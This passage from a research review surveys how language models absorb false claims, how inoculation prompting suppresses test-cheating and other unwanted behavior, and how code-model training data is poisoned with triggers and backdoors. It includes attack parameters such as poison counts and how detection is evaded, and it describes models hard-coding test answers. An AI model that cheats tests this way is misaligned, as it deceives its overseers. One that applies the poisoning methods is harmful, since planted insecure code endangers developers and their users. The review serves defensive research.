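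Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more natural cues in *Believe It or Not*. They trained models on documents that presented false claims as true. Some versions cited well-known people and institutions, some cited believable invented ones, and some cited none. This made no clear difference to how strongly the models came to believe the claims, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some measures.

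This doesn't contradict the tag experiment, because Slocum and colleagues never trained the models to connect those names with reliability. Ordinary training may not teach that connection either. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that pre-training mixes documents from many sources without recording where each came from. A model therefore has to tell sources apart mainly by style.

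### Documents labeled as false

Slocum and colleagues also tested explicit warnings. They usually fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 model-written documents about one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In one case, the documents treated 450°F as the standard temperature for baking a cake, when the correct figure is about 350°F. After this training, the model used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

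The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document. The short version described the document as synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. Both weakened the model's belief in blatantly false claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Even a label describing the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan" didn't weaken the model's belief in the plausible claims.

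The model could understand the warnings, since it easily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. During training, it either didn't apply this ability or absorbed the claims anyway.

The training loss probably explains this. A warning takes up a sentence or two, and the model still has to predict the several hundred tokens that follow. If those tokens describe bakers as using 450°F, learning the claim helps the model predict them, and nothing in the training rewards it for later answering 350°F.

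The researchers did prevent the false beliefs when they trained on chats instead of documents and began each chat with a system prompt that gave the false account and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer acted on the claim. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents only partly worked, and a plain warning in chats failed for plausible claims, so both the instruction and the chat format seem to matter. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary beliefs, but they didn't test this directly.

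Models can fail to use a reliability label correctly even when it is in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor whose reliability was stated. When the predictor was described as right 0% of the time, its hint should have made the suggested answer less likely, but both models still moved towards that answer.

Training can also teach a model to accept marked text as true. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a "facts" tag that stated the relevant fact. They included some true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. When they then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions, the model treated the facts as its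 own knowledge, without citing the tag, in 86% of answers, up from 9% before training.

### Asking for the bad behavior

Inoculation prompting marks training examples with an instruction. During training, developers include an instruction to produce behavior they don't want, and train the model on outputs that show that behavior. They leave the instruction out when they use the model. Two teams published the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title.

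In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the trained model answered in English, often in capitals, once the instruction was removed.

The researchers' explanation is that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising. Suppose that a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. These numbers are invented, but they show the difference in loss:

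- Without the instruction, the loss is −log 0.01, or 4.61.
- With the instruction, it is −log 0.90, or 0.11.

In the second case, the model has little left to learn about answering in Spanish. It still gives capital letters a low probability, so training continues to reinforce them.

The instruction also worked when only some examples had it. Tan and colleagues mixed Spanish and French answers in equal numbers and added the instruction only to the Spanish ones. The model then answered in French. When no examples had the instruction, it used Spanish about 60% of the time.

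Whether an instruction works depends on what it describes. One experiment trained models on code with hidden security flaws, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code largely prevented this broader effect, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors failed to. Calling the model "a malicious, evil assistant" also prevented the broader effect, but the model still wrote insecure code. Marking an example can therefore keep a model from learning one behavior from it without preventing it from learning others.

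Even an arbitrary mark can work if the model has learned what it means. The researchers first trained a model to answer in Spanish as "Bob" and in capitals as "Alice". In later training, "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as the plain instruction did, but "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals.

### Code that cheats on a test

In the experiment closest to one on code comments, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on short Python problems, each with one visible test. Every target answer cheated by hard-coding the test's expected result. For `find_item`, such an answer might return 2 because the visible test used `[4, 7, 4]`.

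The inoculated training prompts included an explicit instruction to cheat, for example that the code "should only work on the provided test case". After training, the researchers prompted the model without this instruction and ran each program it wrote on the visible test and two hidden ones. A program counted as correct if it passed all three, and as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones.

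Inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the same answers without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, they also solved more problems than the original model, although every training answer was a cheat. The researchers think the model still learned useful skills from these answers, such as following the format and writing valid Python.

Two comparisons strengthen the result. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and testing was not enough by itself. All four inoculation instructions also worked better than training without them and asking for a general solution at test time.

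However, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training. That fits poorly with the idea that inoculation works by making the behavior unsurprising, unless the instructions raised the probability of cheating too little to show up in the model's answers.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports a similar experiment on larger, newer models. It uses a variant called stratified inoculation, which adds examples that pair correct code with prompts that don't ask for cheating. The table shows how often the models hard-coded answers to new problems.

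| Model | No inoculation, cheating not requested | Inoculated, cheating not requested | Inoculated, cheating requested | Original model, cheating requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 40.1% |

The drop to about 5% is large, but some of it may come from the added examples of correct code, which directly show the model what to do when nobody asks it to cheat.

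The last two columns show that the training did teach Qwen and OLMo to cheat. When asked to cheat, both did so about twice as often as before training. Gemma already cheated almost every time it was asked, so its figures are little help here. The mark limited the cheating to certain prompts but didn't stop the models from learning it.

Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English instruction with a new token, trained to represent the behavior, and deleted the token before anyone used the model. Requests for cheating then succeeded 30% of the time with Qwen and 10% with OLMo, but still 74% of the time with Gemma. They conclude that their method hides the behavior rather than removing it.

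### How marked behavior comes back

Other studies from 2026 found that the hidden behavior can return without a direct request. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested inoculated models trained on data that led them to identify as Hitler. These models never did so without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. Close paraphrases of that prompt had a similar effect. In a related test, even a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless model ("Adopt a HHH LLM character") increased harmful answers.

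A negated mark can also act as a trigger. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked bad training data with a special "quarantine" token. After training, every tested prompt containing the token increased bad behavior, and prompts that negated the inoculation instruction often did too. The models responded more to the token than to the meaning of the surrounding sentence. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that produced internal activations closest to those from the inoculation prompt brought back the most bad behavior.

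Adding clean examples reduces the problem. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared ordinary and stratified inoculation on prompts that didn't request the bad behavior. Stratified inoculation led to less of that behavior in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

Inoculation can also reduce performance somewhat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied arithmetic puzzles in which a model could cheat by editing the puzzle or its test. About 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of the puzzles. Inoculation during reinforcement learning kept cheating below 20%, but the model also legitimately solved fewer puzzles, and that number only partly recovered. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best, keeping cheating near zero while the model solved about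 78% of the puzzles.

Developers who can identify individual bad examples may do better to delete them than to mark them. Inoculation is more useful when developers know what is wrong with a dataset but not which examples are affected. In the coding experiment by Wichers and colleagues, adding the inoculation instruction to clean examples did no significant harm.

The context also has to be present when the model learns the behavior. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as acceptable. The model came to describe cheating favorably, but when it later learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Describing cheating as acceptable in the prompt during reinforcement learning, a method called inoculation, did prevent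 this. Jose and Stastny also report that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from inoculation in a similar setting.

### Why a warning and an instruction differ

Behaviors can depend on the prompt more easily than facts can. Models already answer in Spanish when asked and in English otherwise, and inoculation builds on this ability. But the right temperature for baking a cake is the same whatever the prompt contains, so a model is unlikely to learn to use a false temperature only after a warning.

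This can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction to pretend also kept false facts from spreading. The wording of the mark also seems to matter. A warning labels a document as false, but the model still has to predict it. An instruction gives the model a reason to produce the false text in that conversation, and that reason no longer applies when the prompt is absent.

The random tags partly worked on facts, even though they were not instructions. In that experiment, the first stage included questions that the model got wrong if it relied on statements with the unreliable tag, whereas the documents with warnings came with no such questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried skipping the first stage and using "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model then answered better from the "is" statements than from the "is not" statements when asked directly for a name, but not when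 asked about facts such as the person's country. The ordinary words "is not" were therefore a weaker mark of unreliability than one might expect, perhaps because the model had not practiced using them to answer questions.

These studies used different models, training methods and measures, so this account is a plausible reading of them and not an established result.

### What a label might do to a false comment

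None of this evidence comes from comments, so any conclusion about them is an inference. Suppose researchers put the line `# WARNING: the docstring below is false.` above `find_item`, whose docstring wrongly says "first" instead of "last".

The effect would probably depend on what the model has to produce. If it trains on the whole file, it has to predict the false docstring as well as the code. The docstring is plausible, and warnings did little against plausible claims, so the model might still learn to associate backward loops with the word "first". The correct code beneath the docstring could weaken this association, whereas the documents about cakes contained no such correction.

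If the model instead has to answer what `find_item([4, 7, 4], 4)` returns, with 2 as the target, the label makes the task easier because the model can ignore every docstring that has a warning without checking it against the code. It would then learn nothing about unlabeled false comments. It might even trust unlabeled comments more, because all of those in its training data were true.

Marking examples with an instruction suits a different task. If the prompt asks for a docstring that gets the direction of the search wrong, and the target is that docstring, the model may write fewer false docstrings unprompted and would probably get better at writing them on request. Neither change would help it interpret a false docstring that someone else wrote.

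A useful experiment would label only some of the false comments as unreliable, so that the model still had to check the rest against the code. The test would need to include false comments without labels and true comments with them. A model that relied only on the labels would misjudge both kinds.

Real projects contain some weaker marks of unreliability. Version histories record when a comment and the code beneath it were each last changed. A comment older than its code is more likely to be out of date, though it is not necessarily false. *The SMeL Test* suggests training models with information about where each document came from, and edit dates could serve the same purpose for comments. In the tag experiment, the effect grew as the tags became more reliable, so the benefit of edit dates would depend on how well they predict which comments are wrong.

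## Data poisoning through code and comments

In data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples to give the trained model a chosen fault. The attacker usually has no access to the model, but many code datasets come from public projects, which anyone can publish.

Accidental errors in training data are varied and scattered over many subjects, while planted errors are systematic and concentrate on one situation, such as the choice of an encryption method. Many attacks also tie the fault to a trigger, a pattern in the input that switches it on. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Researchers call such a fault a backdoor.

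Average scores are therefore a poor way to detect poisoning. If one test problem in 1,000 involves encryption, a poisoned model that gets every such problem wrong scores at most a tenth of a percentage point lower.

### Early attacks on code completion

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues were the first to poison code-completion models. They tried to make the models suggest three insecure choices, including ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns in the original data because it encrypts identical blocks identically. The table gives the results for a model based on GPT-2 after they added poisoned files to its training data.

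| Insecure choice | Top suggestion, before → after | Model's confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 0.0% → 100% | 7.8% → 88.2% |
| Outdated connection protocol | 2.2% → 90.5% | 21.4% → 60.9% |
| Too few rounds of password processing | 0.6% → 77.4% | 8.0% → 24.5% |

On ordinary completions, the right answer was among the model's first five suggestions about 93% of the time, both before and after the attack. An older type of model was harder to poison. Its confidence in ECB stayed at 0.0%, but its confidence in the outdated protocol rose to 37%.

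The researchers also ran attacks that each targeted the files of a single project. The GPT-2 model then ranked ECB first in about half of the test cases from the targeted projects and in 22% of those from other projects. Someone testing the model on unrelated code could therefore underestimate the danger to the target.

These models are long out of date, but people may still accept such suggestions. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024), a review of research on language models and code security, describes a laboratory study in which developers who used a poisoned model were more likely to introduce insecure code.

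*TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) found that models can also learn to write insecure code from text placed in docstrings, which security scanners usually skip.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that was poisoned. If an attack's success depended on that share, large models would be safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would need far more documents to reach the same share.

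In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

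"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the test was coarse. The number of poisoned documents needed could have risen from, say, 120 to 240 as the models grew, and 250 would still have worked every time. However, the backdoors took hold at similar points in training across model sizes, especially with 500 documents, which suggests that any increase was small.

Producing gibberish is much simpler than writing insecure code. The researchers also got a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. None of these tests measured whether a model writes insecure code.

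The study also leaves open how long such backdoors last. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the switch to German, but the study did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Planting false descriptions of code

In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest to an experiment on misleading comments. They fine-tuned three small models to write docstrings for Java methods. In every poisoned example, the input contained a trigger and the target output was the same false docstring. In one illustration, the code reverses a string, but the docstring describes it as loading training data safely from disk.

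With 20 poisoned examples among 300,000, the most successful attack made CodeT5 write the false docstring for 83% of the new methods that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the false docstring appeared less than 0.07% of the time. The related model CodeT5+ reached 61%. None of the attacks worked on the third model, PLBART, at this dataset size, but one with 8 poisoned examples among 10,000 worked 89% of the time.

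Here too, the share of poisoned examples was a poor predictor of whether the attack would work. When 0.01% of the training examples were poisoned, the attack failed with 10,000 examples (one poisoned) but worked with 200,000 (20 poisoned).

The amount of clean data also mattered. When the researchers put 20 poisoned examples into the full dataset of 454,451, the attack success rate on CodeT5 fell from 83% to 2%, and no attack on any model exceeded 14%. This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' result. Twenty examples may be close to the minimum needed to poison these models on large datasets, so that a little more clean data is enough to make the attack fail. Souly and colleagues' attack also failed when they used too few poisoned documents.

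Batch size also affected how often the attacks succeeded. With 0.1% of the examples poisoned, the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average when the models updated their parameters after every example, but less than 5% of the time when the models updated after every 32. Larger batches aren't necessarily a good defense, because the models also made far fewer updates and wrote worse docstrings. PLBART's score for similarity to the original docstrings fell from about 18 to 2.7.

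### Poisoned code without an obvious trigger

An attacker can also poison training data without a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) used a dataset of 1,200 task descriptions paired with Python code and replaced up to 20% of the code with insecure versions that did the same job. The unchanged descriptions were still true.

After fine-tuning on this data, three small models produced code about as similar to the reference code as before. That measure can easily miss a security flaw, since secure and insecure versions of a function may differ by only a few tokens. Improta doesn't report how often the models wrote insecure code. But *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023), whose dataset Improta extended, found that poisoned models wrote insecure code and that the correctness of their output did not change.

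Larger models are vulnerable too. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used the formatting of a developer's existing code as the trigger. When that formatting was present, a poisoned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote code that failed to check its input properly in up to 95% of cases. Its pass@1 on two standard benchmarks fell by less than 6%. However, the attacker in this scenario fine-tunes the whole model on roughly 14,000 to 33,000 examples for each type of flaw and then publishes it, so the result doesn't show what a few planted files could do.

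Some poisoning is meant to lower ordinary performance. The method in *Train in Vain* (2026) protects code datasets by making them less useful to anyone who trains on them without permission. Models fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned solved clearly fewer problems than the baseline, even with three or five attempts at each. For StarCoder, poisoning 1% of the data cancelled most of the benefit of fine-tuning. A developer could notice this kind of poisoning by testing the model before and after training, but would probably miss a hidden security flaw.

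### How well detection works

Detectors look for poisoned examples before or after a first round of training. Static analysis scans the code for known insecure patterns. The spectral signatures method uses statistics to look for examples that a trained model represents unusually.

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for removing poisoned examples from training data. Human-written code is repetitive, so a planted trigger tends to look out of place. The tool uses a simple language model to find tokens whose removal makes the code more predictable across the whole dataset, then discards every example that contains them.

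| Method | Poisoned data | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis (Improta) | 5%, no trigger | 58% | 7% |
| Static analysis (Improta) | 20%, no trigger | 62% | 4% |
| Spectral signatures, best model (Improta) | 20%, no trigger | 25% | 6% |
| Spectral signatures (Wang and colleagues) | 20 in 300,000, with trigger | 0% | 0.01% |
| Predictability of code (Sun and colleagues) | 20 test settings, with trigger | 100% | 8.3% |

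The complete failure of spectral signatures in the fourth row is partly due to the setup. The method could flag only 30 of the 300,000 examples, 1.5 times the number poisoned. Earlier studies reported precision above 90% with the same method when 1% of the data was poisoned, so the method seems to need many poisoned examples to work.

Sun and colleagues' result is the most encouraging, but their method depends on finding a trigger that looks out of place. It would find little in Improta's data, where the insecure code is ordinary code, and it might also miss a fluent false docstring.

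Its false alarms would be tolerable in some cases. In a dataset of 300,000 examples, a false-alarm rate of 8.3% would mean discarding about 25,000 clean examples to remove 20 poisoned ones. But in the summarization study described earlier, randomly discarding half of a similar dataset barely hurt CodeT5+.

### Removing comments as a defense

Because attackers can hide text in comments, developers could delete all comments before training. This would stop a model from learning anything from them, including false descriptions and insecure code inside docstrings. None of these poisoning studies measured how well deleting comments works.

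Deleting comments from the training data would not stop most of the attacks in this section. Improta planted insecure code as ordinary code, as did Schuster and colleagues. Tran and colleagues used formatting as the trigger. Wang and colleagues used three kinds of trigger, only one of which was a comment. Their models were also being trained to write comments, so deleting the comments would leave nothing to train on.

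How much removing comments from training data hurts a model depends on the task. In the bug-repair study by Vitale and colleagues, comments helped CodeT5+ far less when it had trained without them, but a model had written those comments from the repaired code. Fewer than 20% of the methods in the original dataset had any comments, and many of those comments were of little use, such as "Argh!!! This method is WRONG!" Removing the original comments from training would probably have hurt performance much less.

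Song, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Code Needs Comments*, compared two kinds of Python data for further training of language models. After training on code with all comments removed, a model solved 16.5% of the problems on one benchmark and 19.0% on another, compared with 23.2% and 29.2% after training on code with many added comments. This comparison overstates how much deleting comments hurts performance, because the second dataset had more comments than ordinary code and the researchers had also filtered out poor files.

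The loss may be smaller for tasks that rely less on ordinary language. *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical Inference Performance?* (2024) found that models trained on Python without comments kept their accuracy on formal logic problems "to some extent". *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* reports an argument that fine-tuning doesn't always require comments.

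A narrower filter could delete only the comments that contain code. It would keep most descriptions and remove insecure code hidden in docstrings, but it would miss false descriptions written in ordinary words. If all comments were removed from the training data, the model might also ignore or misread every comment in its prompts.

### Why a clean majority is not enough

It may seem that a false pattern should lose out when nearly all the training data is clean. But what a model learns to write in a given situation depends mostly on the examples of that situation:

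local share = poisoned examples of the situation / all examples of the situation

In Wang and colleagues' dataset of 300,000 examples, 20 (0.0067%) were poisoned, and these were the only ones with the trigger. The other 299,980 showed that a docstring should match its code, but not what to write when the trigger was present. The model could therefore lower its loss by learning an exception for the trigger.

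This may also explain how attacks can work without a trigger. Few programs choose an encryption mode, so a modest number of poisoned files could outnumber the clean files that choose one.

Local share can't be the whole explanation, because it was still 100% when the attack on the full dataset mostly failed. The pattern also has to appear often enough for a model to learn it, and enough clean training can prevent or undo that learning. So models sometimes end up not following a false pattern, but mostly clean data doesn't guarantee this.

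Wang and colleagues' result is particularly relevant to discounting because the models had the code as input when they wrote the false docstrings. They learned to make this exception despite having that code and training on hundreds of thousands of mostly accurate examples. The models were small and old, though, and nothing in their training rewarded them for checking a description against the code. Whether a current model would resist better is untested.

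The same mechanism could undermine training meant to teach models to discount misleading comments. A model might learn to recognize manufactured false comments by their stock phrases instead of checking them against the code. Since 20 examples were enough to create a backdoor in CodeT5, a model could learn this shortcut even from a phrase that appears in only a small part of the training set.
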